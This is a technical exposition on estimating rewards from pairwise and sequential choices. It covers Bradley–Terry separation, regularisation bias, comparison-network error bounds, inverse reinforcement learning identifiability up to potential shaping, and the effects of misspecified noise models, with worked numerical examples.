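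Their simulations show how many answers it can take to avoid this. In one set with 50 weights, most samples had no finite estimate with up to about 150 comparisons, and nearly all had one before 354. The typical error came close to the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimates only after about 1,650 comparisons. Another simulation used 24 weights based on a survey in which university employees chose between flights. Finite estimates almost always existed by 192 comparisons, but their errors were still well above the minimum.

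### What regularisation repairs

Regularisation adds a penalty or a constraint that keeps the estimate finite. For example, a ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)d² from the log-likelihood. With 20 wins out of 20, the estimated gap is 2.1 for λ = 1, 3.9 for λ = 0.1 and 5.8 for λ = 0.01. The answers are the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the penalty. If the analyst instead caps the gap at 5, the estimate is 5. Li and Xu make the general point that when answers are separated, the size of the estimate depends mainly on the strength of the regularisation.

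Another approach is to add made-up comparisons to the record, and Fang and colleagues describe a Bayesian prior that has the same effect. One extra win for each of A and B would make the score 21 to 1 and the estimate log 21 = 3.0. When there is only one pair, a correction by the statistician David Firth adds half a win to each side, which gives log(20.5/0.5) = 3.7. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate gaps in small samples, and Firth designed his correction to remove the leading part of this bias. Li and Xu found in simulations that Firth's estimates were more stable than ordinary ones in small samples, but they know of no finite-sample error bounds for his estimates when there are many weights.

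A ridge penalty adds its own bias, which varies with the size of the gap. Suppose A beats B 731 times out of 1,000, and E beats F 998 times out of 1,000. Without a penalty, the estimated gaps are 1.00 and 6.21. With λ = 1, they are 0.99 and 4.96. The penalty hardly changes the small gap but reduces the large one by a fifth, because such lopsided choices give little information about the gap's exact size. This can matter if a system later trades the two gaps off against each other.

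The bias disappears as the data grow if the penalty on the total log-likelihood stays fixed. A fixed penalty on the average log-likelihood is equivalent to a penalty on the total that grows in proportion to the data, so the bias remains. If the true gap is 1, for example, subtracting 0.005d² from the average makes the estimate converge to 0.95.

### When the number of options grows

The convergence argument was for a fixed set of options. In many applications, new options arrive with new data, and each adds another reward to estimate. Maximum likelihood can then fail to find the true rewards, even with a correct model and infinitely many comparisons.

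The maximum likelihood estimate of the reward gap between two options, A and B, can converge to twice the true gap. This happens if nobody compares A with B directly and people instead compare each of a stream of new options once with A and once with B. A new option that beats both or loses to both gets an estimated reward of plus or minus infinity and provides no information about the gap. For any candidate gap d, the likelihood is highest when each of the other new options, which win once and lose once, is placed exactly halfway between A and B. An option that lost to A and beat B then contributes σ(d/2)² to the likelihood, and one that beat A and lost to B contributes σ(−d/2)². If the true gap is Δ and β = 1, options of the first kind are exp(Δ) times as common as those of the second, so they make up a share σ(Δ) of the total. The likelihood is therefore highest when σ(d/2) = σ(Δ), which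 gives d = 2Δ.

Estimation works much better when each option is in many comparisons. Fang and colleagues trace the theory to Simons and Yao, who proved in 1999 that if every option is compared with every other, all the estimates converge together to the true rewards as the number of options grows, even if the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed. With 1,000 options and one comparison per pair, each option is in 999 comparisons. Later work showed that a small random selection of pairs is enough, as long as every pair is equally likely to be selected and that probability is somewhat above the level needed to connect the comparison graph.

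Real comparison graphs are less even, and in October 2026 Han and colleagues proved an error bound that does not require evenness. They treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each compared pair is a wire. The wire's resistance is the squared standard error of the gap estimated from that pair alone. Resistances along a chain add up, and parallel routes lower the total. The effective resistance between two options is the resistance of the single wire that would replace the whole network between them.

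For example, suppose people compare each pair of A, B and C 1,000 times, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1. The direct wire from A to C has a resistance of 0.0095, and the route through B has a resistance of 0.0051 + 0.0051 = 0.0102. In parallel, they have an effective resistance of 0.0049. The standard error of the estimated reward gap between A and C is the square root of this, 0.070, compared with 0.098 from the direct comparisons alone.

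The other quantity in the bound is the spectral gap, which measures how well connected the whole network is. To define it, we assign each option a number so that the numbers average zero and their squares add up to one. We then take the squared difference between the numbers of the two options in each comparison, weight it by p(1 − p), and add up the results. The spectral gap is the smallest total that any such assignment can give. It is small if few comparisons join two large groups of options, or if some option takes part in only a few comparisons.

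For n options with β = 1 and true rewards in a bounded range, Han and colleagues show that with high probability the error in every estimated gap is at most a constant times

√(R log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where R is the effective resistance between the two options and λ₂ is the spectral gap. The theorem requires λ₂ to grow faster than (log n)². The square-root term reflects random error in the gap between these two options. The other term allows for the curvature of the logistic function, through which errors in other options' rewards can bias the estimate.

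The example with new options shows why low resistance alone is not enough. Each new option creates another route between A and B, so their effective resistance falls towards zero. But each new option takes part in only two comparisons, so the spectral gap stays small and the theorem does not apply. Han and colleagues analyse a version in which people compare each new option L times with A and L times with B. When A and B have rewards of log 2 and −log 2 and the others have rewards of 0, the estimated difference between A's and B's rewards is too large by about 3/(4L). With L = 1,000 and 100,000 other options, this bias is 0.00075 and the standard deviation of the random error is 0.0003. The estimate is very accurate, but an ordinary confidence interval would usually miss the true difference. Adding more options would reduce the random error but not the bias.

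Yan finds a similar bias in estimates of effects that many comparisons share, such as the advantage of playing at home. The estimate is consistent as competitors are added, but its limiting distribution is not centred on the true value, so Yan derives a correction. If 1,000 teams all play each other once, the estimate of home advantage depends on 499,500 games, while the estimate of each team's strength depends on only 999. Small errors in the strengths can bias the estimate of home advantage, and this bias can be noticeable because that estimate has much less random error than the strengths do.

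Han and colleagues also apply their bound to random designs in which some pairs are much more likely to be compared than others. With n options, all the estimates converge together if n times the lowest comparison probability for any pair grows faster than (log n)². For 10,000 options, (log n)² is about 85. The theorem does not give exact constants, so 85 is only a rough guide to how many of the 9,999 others each option needs to be compared with.

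### From linear rewards to neural networks

This theory fits well with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Fang and colleagues list 136,000 human votes there between 53 models, so each model took part in about 5,000 comparisons on average. They also list HH-RLHF, a dataset for training reward models, which has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers. Each answer appears in one comparison on average, so most answers have not both won and lost. Separate rewards for these answers would have no finite estimates, but a reward model scores all of them with one function.

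The theory is most complete when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a linear function of a language model's internal representation, fitting it is logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. Li and Xu prove that, with k weights, somewhat more than k^1.5 comparisons are enough for a finite estimate with high probability, assuming that the questions cover all directions in feature space fairly evenly and that the log odds are bounded. Reaching the best possible accuracy may take up to about k² comparisons, because the bias in maximum likelihood can exceed the random error until then.

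These numbers are large for language models. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model, has a representation of 4,096 features. For k = 4,096, k^1.5 is 262,144 and k² is about 17 million. Li and Xu's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their simulations finite estimates appeared well below k^1.5. But when there are 4,096 or fewer comparisons and their feature differences are linearly independent, the estimate is never finite. Whatever people choose, some set of weights ranks every chosen answer above the rejected one, so the data are separated.

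Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Pukdee and colleagues' result about KL divergence still holds, because it does not depend on the form of the reward function. If the network can represent the true reward and training finds the global optimum with unlimited data, the model reproduces the true choice probabilities for the pairs that people compare. But the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the network's parameters, so training isn't guaranteed to find this optimum. Li and Xu's error bounds don't cover networks trained this way. Fang and colleagues cite several recent papers on the consistency of reward models, and such results need their own assumptions about the network and the data.

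Separation remains a problem for neural networks. If a network ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one in every training comparison, doubling the weights of its final linear layer doubles every reward gap and raises the likelihood, so there is again no finite maximum. The size of the learned gaps then depends on when the developers stop training and how strongly they penalise large weights, even if people's choices follow the softmax rule exactly.

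## What changes when each choice affects later ones?

A person who takes a job or replaces an engine changes what they can choose next year. They may accept a lower reward now to have better options later, so the option they pick most often need not have the highest immediate reward.

Analysts usually model choices that affect later ones as a Markov decision process. At each step, the person is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). They then move to a new state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at the next step is worth 1.8 now.

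Suppose a person chooses among A, B and C one evening, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A leaves them tired the next day, and B and C leave them rested. A tired day has reward 0 and a rested day has reward 2, and then the problem ends. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 2 in total, B is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 and C is worth 1.8. If the softmax rule with β = 1 applies to these totals, the person chooses B 55% of the time, A 25% and C 20%. An analyst who ignored the next day would conclude that B's reward is 0.8 higher than A's, when it is 1 lower.

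### The soft Bellman equation

Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, including later rewards, and V(s) for the value of being in state s before choosing. The soft Bellman equation links them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)).

E averages over the states that may follow s and a, and the sum runs over the actions available in s. The person takes action a with probability

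π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

which is the softmax rule with Q in place of r. The function π is the person's policy.

In the example, V is 0 for a tired day, 2 for a rested day and log(7.39 + 16.44 + 6.05) = 3.40 for the evening. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q instead, which would give the evening a value of 2.8.

The soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. We can find it by starting from any guess for Q, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most δ for every action, their values of V differ by at most δ, because adding δ to every Q adds exactly δ to V. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γδ, so each pass brings the guesses closer together.

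### One model from two fields

Econometricians reached this equation through dynamic discrete choice, which extends the Gumbel-noise derivation of softmax to sequences. At each step, the person sees a new random shock for each action and takes the action with the highest sum of Q(s, a) and its shock. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of this highest sum is V(s). The shocks must also be independent across steps, which rules out lasting tastes that the analyst does not observe.

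The "causal" form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart had developed by 2010, extends the entropy derivation instead. In each state, the person chooses action probabilities that maximise the expected Q plus the entropy bonus, and the maximum is again V(s).

Q therefore satisfies the same soft Bellman equation in both models. Because this equation has only one solution, Kang concludes that the two models have the same Q and the same policy, and give every sequence of states and actions the same probability. So results from either field also apply to the other.

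This model is easily confused with a third, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, where the person applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal values. They choose noisily now but plan as if they will always choose the best action later. The two models differ when later states offer several actions. Suppose a rested day offers two activities, each with a reward of 2. The day's ordinary value is 2, but its soft value is 2 + log 2 = 2.69. In a choice between A and B, the Boltzmann-rational person picks B 69% of the time, while the person who follows the soft Bellman equation picks it 81% of the time.

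The analyst's model therefore affects the estimate. Suppose the analyst knows the rewards of both kinds of day and sees the person pick B over A 81% of the time. A's reward is 1 higher than B's under the soft Bellman equation, but only 0.38 higher under the Boltzmann-rational model.

### Behaviour reveals the reward only up to potential shaping

Suppose the analyst knows β, γ, the transition probabilities and the person's exact policy. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives

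Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = (1/β) log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)].

As with single choices, the policy fixes the differences in value between actions in the same state, but not their overall level.

To see what this means for the reward, write Q(s, a) as V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s) and substitute it into the soft Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The policy supplies the first term, but the analyst does not observe V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V could be any function of the state. Choose any function v and use it in place of V to define a reward. If v is the value function, then Q(s, a) is v(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). Substituting this into the definition of V gives

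(1/β) log Σ π(a|s) exp(β v(s)) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. It is the only solution, and the resulting policy is π.

Now take two rewards r and r̃ that produce the same policy, and let Φ be the difference between their value functions. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ in this way. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) free probabilities, so n numbers remain unknown. If γ = 0, shaping adds a separate constant in each state, just as comparisons within prompts leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends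 the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined for events that never happen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the Boltzmann-rational model leaves the same ambiguity. In that model, we can work out how far each action's value falls short of the optimum by comparing its probability with that of the most likely action, but we still don't know the optimal value of each state. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity in both models. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, rewards of 2 and 0 for reaching them produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 2.

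### The log-policy as a reward

Setting v to zero in every state gives a simple reward that fits the behaviour, (1/β) log π(a|s). In the example it is −1.40 for A, −0.60 for B, −1.60 for C and 0 for either kind of day. Applying softmax to the evening rewards gives back the original probabilities. Every future state has a value of zero, so a person with this reward has no reason to plan ahead. Yet they behave exactly like the original person, who gives up A's higher reward for the sake of the next day.

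Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this substitute is enough to compare policies in the same environment with the same discount factor. Along any path, the shaping terms sum to Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …, where everything cancels except Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount. For example, the value of always choosing B is 0.8 higher than that of always choosing A under both the true reward and the log-policy reward.

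The log-policy can also predict what the person would do if some actions became unavailable. If B disappears, then under both rewards the person would choose A over C 55% of the time. The log-policy can't predict choices when new actions are added, because past choices give no information about an action the person could not take.

### When the transitions change

The equivalent rewards make different predictions once actions lead somewhere new. Take the potential that is −2 for a rested day and 0 everywhere else. Shaping the true reward with it moves the benefit of a rested day into the evening choices that lead to it:

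| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A in the evening | 2 | 2 |
| B in the evening | 1 | 2.8 |
| C in the evening | 0 | 1.8 |
| Tired day | 0 | 0 |
| Rested day | 2 | 0 |

Both rewards give Q values of 2, 2.8 and 1.8 for A, B and C, so they produce identical behaviour. Now suppose A also leaves the person rested. Under the true reward, the values become 3.8, 2.8 and 1.8, and the person chooses A 67% of the time. Under the shaped reward they are still 2, 2.8 and 1.8, so the analyst predicts that the person will still choose B most often. An assistant that maximised the shaped reward would choose B, although A is worth 1 more to the person under the true reward.

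Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a model of past behaviour can fail to predict the effect of a new policy. An analyst can use any of the equivalent rewards to imitate the person in the same environment, but needs more information about the reward to predict behaviour under new transitions.

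The problem is worse if the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can then imply any expected reward for actions whose transition probabilities change. In the earlier example of two equally likely outcomes, if the action starts producing the first outcome every time, it is worth 2 under one fitted reward and 0 under the other.

### Knowing the reward of one action

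One solution is to assume that the analyst already knows the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this assumption identifies all the other rewards. In the economist John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine.

Let a₀ be the anchor action in state s. Its value is V(s) + (1/β) log π(a₀|s) by the softmax rule, and r(s, a₀) + γ E[V(s′)] by the soft Bellman equation. Equating the two gives

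V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ E[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(a₀|s),

where the average is over the states that follow a₀. Everything except V is known, and the equation has one solution because γ is below 1. Once the analyst has V, the formula for r(s, a) gives the reward of every other action.

In the example, each kind of day has only one action, so the analyst must already know that action's reward. Suppose the analyst also knows that C's reward is 0. The value of the evening is then 0 + 1.8 + 1.60 = 3.40. A's value is 3.40 − 1.40 = 2. A tired day is worth 0, so A's reward is also 2. B's value is 2.8, including 1.8 from the rested day, so B's reward is 1.

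Setting all the anchor rewards to zero assumes that the anchor actions are equally good in every state, which cannot be confirmed from choices. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behaviour in the observed environment, since any anchor rewards are compatible with any policy, but the assumption can matter when the environment changes. If the analyst sets the reward of a rested day to 0, the estimates for A, B and C become 0.2, 1 and 0. They fit the original behaviour perfectly, but they rank B above A and lead to the wrong prediction when A no longer leaves the person tired. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a guide to estimation methods, gives the same warning.

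Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea to cases where the analyst instead knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for example from a separate dataset that records rewards.

### Watching the same person in different circumstances

Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour in a second environment can replace the known rewards. Suppose the analyst observes the person before and after A starts to leave them rested, and the log odds of A over B rise from −0.8 to 1. Only the state that A leads to has changed, so the increase of 1.8 must be 0.9 times the difference in value between a rested and a tired day. That difference is therefore 2, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's.

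The reward remains ambiguous in one way, as it did when all trajectories reached the same checkpoint. Adding 1 to both day rewards and subtracting 0.9 from every evening reward changes no choice in either environment.

The general theorem rules out such cases. Let the environments have discount factors γ and γ̃, and write E and Ẽ for averages under their transition probabilities. The reward is identifiable up to one constant if the equation

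w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)], for all states and actions,

has no solutions in which both w and w̃ vary between states. Each side of the equation is a shaping term, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The condition therefore means that no change to the reward, other than a constant, counts as potential shaping in both environments. There is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition tends to hold when the actions have varied effects.

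Even when it holds, environments that are too similar give imprecise estimates. Suppose the change gives A only a 5% chance of leaving the person rested. The log odds then rise by 0.09, and the analyst must divide that rise by 0.045 to find the value difference between the two kinds of day. An error of 0.05 in the measured rise becomes an error of 1.1 in the value difference.

The method also assumes that the reward stays the same and that the person understands the new transitions. If they don't realise that A now leaves them rested, their choices will not change, and the analyst will conclude that a rested day is worth no more than a tired one.

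A deadline can provide similar information within a single environment. As it approaches, choices depend on fewer future rewards, until at the last step only the immediate reward and any final payoff matter. If the analyst knows the final payoff and the reward function does not change over time, the change in choices near the deadline can identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the person can reach every state by the final step, this works exactly when different action sequences distribute the person's time among the states in sufficiently varied ways.

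### Rewards that depend only on the state

The analyst can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. Actions in the same state then differ only in where they lead, so the log odds of choosing a over b must equal βγ times the difference between the expected values of the next states. The analyst can check whether any function V satisfies all of these equations. In the example, none does. B and C both lead to a rested day, so the person would have to choose B and C equally often, but they choose B 2.7 times as often as C. The assumption also leaves out any direct drawback of an action, such as the effort or money it takes.

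If the assumption is true, identification depends on how the states are connected. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the person can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. When transitions are deterministic and each state offers a choice of all its possible successors, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Suppose a person alternates between home and work, and can choose only which room to go to next. The rooms at home are linked to each other, as are the rooms at work, but no room at home is linked to a room at work. Adding 0.9 to the reward of every room at home and subtracting 1 from the reward of every room at work would leave behaviour unchanged.

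Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) relies on this kind of structure. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learned policy's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that the split recovers a state-only reward if transitions are deterministic, all states are linked and training reaches its exact equilibrium. With random transitions, two actions can lead to different distributions over next states but have the same expected potential, so identification needs a further condition on the transitions.

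### Estimating the reward from a finite record

Rust's nested fixed-point method (1987) applies maximum likelihood to sequential choices. The analyst writes the reward as a function of a few parameters. For each candidate set of parameters, a computer solves the soft Bellman equation and calculates the likelihood of the recorded actions, and an outer search looks for the set with the highest likelihood. The estimates are consistent if the true reward has the assumed form, the data and normalisation identify its parameters, and the transition probabilities are known or consistently estimated. The main difficulty is computation. Six state variables with ten values each give a million states. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error in Q a thousandfold takes about 66 passes through all of them, and at γ = 0.99 it takes nearly 700. The search must repeat this for every candidate.

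In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the repeated solutions. Their method first estimates the conditional choice probabilities, which are the probabilities of each action in each state, from observed frequencies. The analyst substitutes these frequencies and the estimated transition probabilities into the anchor equation and solves it for V. The frequencies converge to the true probabilities if the person keeps visiting every state and taking every action there. Estimates are imprecise when the anchor action is rare, because the equation uses the logarithm of its probability. If the person takes the anchor action in about 1% of 1,000 visits to a state, the estimated logarithm has a standard error of about 0.3. The transition probabilities are also hard to estimate when there are many state variables.

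In 2025, Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain proposed a method that trains a neural network for Q without estimating transition probabilities. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The negative log-likelihood of the actions fixes value differences within each state, and the squared error in the soft Bellman equation at the anchor action fixes the level.

The second loss depends on the average of V over possible next states, but each record contains only one next state. Using that state instead adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the expected loss. If C were equally likely to lead to a tired or a rested day, this would add 0.81 even at the true Q, and the network could reduce the loss by making the two days' values too similar. The method therefore trains another network to predict the average of V(s′) and subtracts γ² times that network's squared prediction error from the loss.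 Subtracting γ times the predicted average from Q then gives the reward. The estimates converge to the truth if the anchor rewards are right, the networks can represent the true functions, and training finds the global optimum. Kang gives conditions under which training does so, and these hold for some very wide networks.

Some methods fit the choices without identifying the reward. IQ-Learn, an imitation method from 2021, also trains a network for Q, but Kang shows that potential shaping leaves the main part of its objective unchanged. A penalty on the size of the reward then determines which of the equivalent rewards it finds. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the equivalent rewards and proves error bounds for estimating it. Such an estimate can converge to a well-defined reward that differs from the person's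 own.

Van der Laan and colleagues estimate quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of a new policy, and give valid confidence intervals for them. Flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and transitions often converge slowly, and plugging them into a formula biases the result. Their method adds a correction based on the differences between observed and predicted behaviour, weighted by how strongly each affects the final quantity. The remaining bias involves only squares and products of the original errors. With 10,000 independent trajectories, for example, errors of 0.05 leave a bias on the order of 0.0025, compared with random error on the order of 0.01. The theory requires that every action have a probability safely above zero and that the analyst fit the machine-learning models on separate trajectories.

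### When the discount factor is unknown

All of these estimators take γ as given. We cannot infer γ from behaviour in a single environment without further assumptions, because Cao and colleagues' construction produces a reward that fits the policy for every γ in [0, 1).

The assumed value of γ can change which option appears to have the higher reward. Suppose the analyst knows the rewards of C and of both kinds of day, but not γ. The observed choices then imply a reward of 1 for B and 0.2 + 2γ for A. If γ = 0.9, A's reward is 2, above B's, but if γ = 0.3, it is 0.8, below B's.

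A change in the transitions can identify γ if the analyst knows the value of the affected states. When A starts to leave the person rested, the log odds of A over B rise by 1.8. If the analyst knows that a rested day is worth 2 more than a tired one, γ must be 1.8/2 = 0.9. If the analyst knows neither γ nor that difference, they can infer only the product of the two from this change.

### People who do not discount exponentially

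With a fixed discount factor, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A common form gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so the fraction lost with each step shrinks as the delay grows.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

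The analyst must therefore also decide how the person deals with their future changes of mind. Skalse and Abate define three types. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

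Skalse and Abate build a softmax model of each type. For problems that always end within a fixed number of steps, they prove that behaviour under the naive and sophisticated models identifies the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping. This form depends on the person's discount function, which matters to anyone who wants to help the person using a different discount function.

For example, suppose the person choosing among A, B and C discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the next day's reward counts for half. An assistant wants to correct for this impatience by using γ = 0.9. If the rewards are 1 for B, 0 for C and 2 for a rested day, the person values A, B and C at 2, 2 and 1. If those rewards are instead 3, 2 and −2, the person values each option the same as before and behaves identically. But with γ = 0.9, B is best under the first set of rewards (2.8 against 2 for A),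 while A is best under the second (2 against 1.2 for B). Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every true reward and all three types of person, provided that the two discount functions give different weights to the next step and that the person's actions can affect which state comes next.

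## What does the estimate converge to when the noise is not softmax?

The softmax rule follows from one particular noise distribution, and the noise in people's choices may have a different one. An annotator who sometimes clicks without reading, for example, makes mistakes that would almost never happen under softmax. Maximum likelihood estimates still converge, but not necessarily to the true rewards.

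### The closest fit

In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White described where they go. Under standard regularity conditions, maximum likelihood with a wrong model converges to the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities in KL divergence. If a person chooses a over b with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

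The average log-likelihood approaches p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which equals −D(p, q) plus a term that depends only on p. Maximising this limit therefore minimises D(p, q), even if the model cannot produce q = p.

With several pairs, the limiting estimate under Bradley–Terry minimises the weighted sum of divergences that Pukdee and colleagues derived. For β = 1, the sum is

Σ s(a, b) D(p(a, b), σ(r(a) − r(b))),

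where s(a, b) is the share of all comparisons that involve a and b. If no reward fits every pair, improving the fit for one pair can worsen it for another, and the shares determine the compromise. Two analysts who study the same person but choose different pairs can get different rewards, even with unlimited data.

The converse of Pukdee and colleagues' result about strong and weak models is also true. Any preferences that fit Bradley–Terry could have come from two independent sources, one for chosen answers and one for rejected ones. For example, if answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, one source can draw the chosen answer with the softmax probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while the other draws the rejected answer uniformly. When the two draws are A and B, A is chosen 2.72 times as often as B, as Bradley–Terry requires.

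### How occasional random choices can reverse a ranking

Suppose a person chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows softmax with β = 1. Their chance of choosing an option whose reward is higher by Δ is

F(Δ) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ).

F, which statisticians call a link function, turns a reward difference into a choice probability. This F never exceeds 0.95, so the log odds never exceed about 2.94, however large the difference is.

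Suppose four options have rewards of 6 for A, 5 for B, 2.5 for E and 0 for C, and the only pairs the person compares are A and C, B and E, and E and C. They choose A over C 94.8% of the time, which gives log odds of 2.9. They choose B over E 88.2% of the time, and E over C equally often, which gives log odds of 2.0 for each pair. The limiting estimates therefore put A 2.9 above C and B 4.0 above C, which ranks B above A even though A has the higher reward. This happens because the random choices shrink the gap of 6 by more than half but each gap of 2.5 by only a fifth.

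The three pairs form no cycle, so Bradley–Terry reproduces all three probabilities exactly, and no check of fit on these data could reveal the problem. The error appears only for a pair the person never compared. The fitted model predicts that they would choose B over A 75% of the time, but they would actually do so 29% of the time.

| Pairs compared, all equally often | A above C | B above C | E above C |
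|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A–C, B–E, E–C | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| The same three and A–B | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| All six pairs | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Adding enough direct comparisons of A and B corrects the order. If they are less than about 12% as common as comparisons of each of the other pairs, the limiting estimate still places B above A.

### Why a balanced design keeps the ranking

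When people compare every pair equally often, a wrong link cannot reverse the ranking if the true link is the same for every pair, is strictly increasing, and satisfies F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ). An option's Borda score is its average chance of being chosen over the others. Raising an option's reward raises its chance against every opponent, so options with higher rewards have higher Borda scores.

Maximum likelihood makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so the options have the same Borda scores under the fitted model as under the person's choices. In both cases, a higher reward means a higher score, so the true and fitted rewards rank the options in the same way.

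*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst could get the ranking in this design by counting wins. In an unbalanced design, an option can win often because it faced weak opponents, so the analyst needs a model to adjust for the opponents, and the adjustment depends on the link. Even in a balanced design, the estimated gaps between rewards can be the wrong size. The argument also fails if some questions are noisier than others, because the link then differs between pairs.

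### When the weights on features survive

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, maximum likelihood can still get the weights right up to a common factor even if the link is wrong. The econometrician Paul Ruud gave conditions for this in 1983. For pairs, let x be the differences between the two options' features, w the true weights and t = w·x the true reward gap. Suppose that among comparisons with the same t, the average difference in each feature is proportional to t. Normally distributed feature differences with mean zero have this property.

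The limiting weights v must satisfy the score equation, which requires the average of (F(t) − σ(v·x))x to be zero. Try v = cw for some number c. The factor in brackets then depends only on t, so we can replace each feature difference by its average at that t, which is proportional to t. The equations for all the features then reduce to a single one:

average of (F(t) − σ(ct)) t = 0.

The left side is positive at c = 0 and negative for very large c, so some positive c solves the equation. The wrong link multiplies all the weights by c, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

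Real features often lack this property. For example, whether an answer contains a citation is a yes-or-no feature, and answer lengths are skewed. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for consistency and concludes that misspecification usually makes the estimates inconsistent. In the paper's simulations, the true weights were −2 and 1. When the model left out a random effect with a standard deviation of 2, the limiting estimates for 1,000 people choosing between two options were −1.17 and 0.67. When it left out strong differences in noise between people, the estimates for 1,000 people and five options were −0.97 and 0.92, which gave the two features nearly equal importance even though the first mattered twice as much.

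Analysts often report robust standard errors in case their model is wrong. These measure how much the estimate varies around its limit, so they don't account for error in the limit itself. In the five-option simulation, robust 80% confidence intervals for the first weight contained the estimate's limit 86% of the time but essentially never contained the true weight of −2.

Accurate predictions also don't show that a model is correctly specified. In every simulation where the wrong model omitted a random effect, it predicted choice probabilities more accurately than the correctly specified model, which had more parameters to estimate.

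Using the wrong noise model affects the estimated sign of a weight less than its estimated size. Guggisberg proves that the sign can be estimated consistently under conditions that are easy to satisfy, so the wrong model can still be used to test whether a feature matters. When a true weight was zero, tests designed to reject that hypothesis 20% of the time rejected it in 10% to 24% of samples.

### Near-duplicate options

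Softmax also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option to the menu never changes the odds between any two of the others. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example involving two recordings of the same symphony.

Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time, and someone adds a copy of A with one word changed. If the person does not care which version of A they get, they will still choose B 27% of the time and split the other 73% evenly between the two versions. Softmax with the original rewards predicts that B's share will fall to about 16%.

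An analyst who sees only choices from the larger menu would estimate A's advantage over B as log(0.366/0.269) = 0.31, although the true advantage is 1. With three versions of A on the menu, each is chosen 24.4% of the time, and the estimated advantage falls to −0.10, so B appears better than A.

The error arises because the Gumbel derivation gives each option independent noise, so every added copy has another chance to look best. Real copies share their noise, and nested logit models, such as Heiss's second model of travel choices, allow for shared noise.

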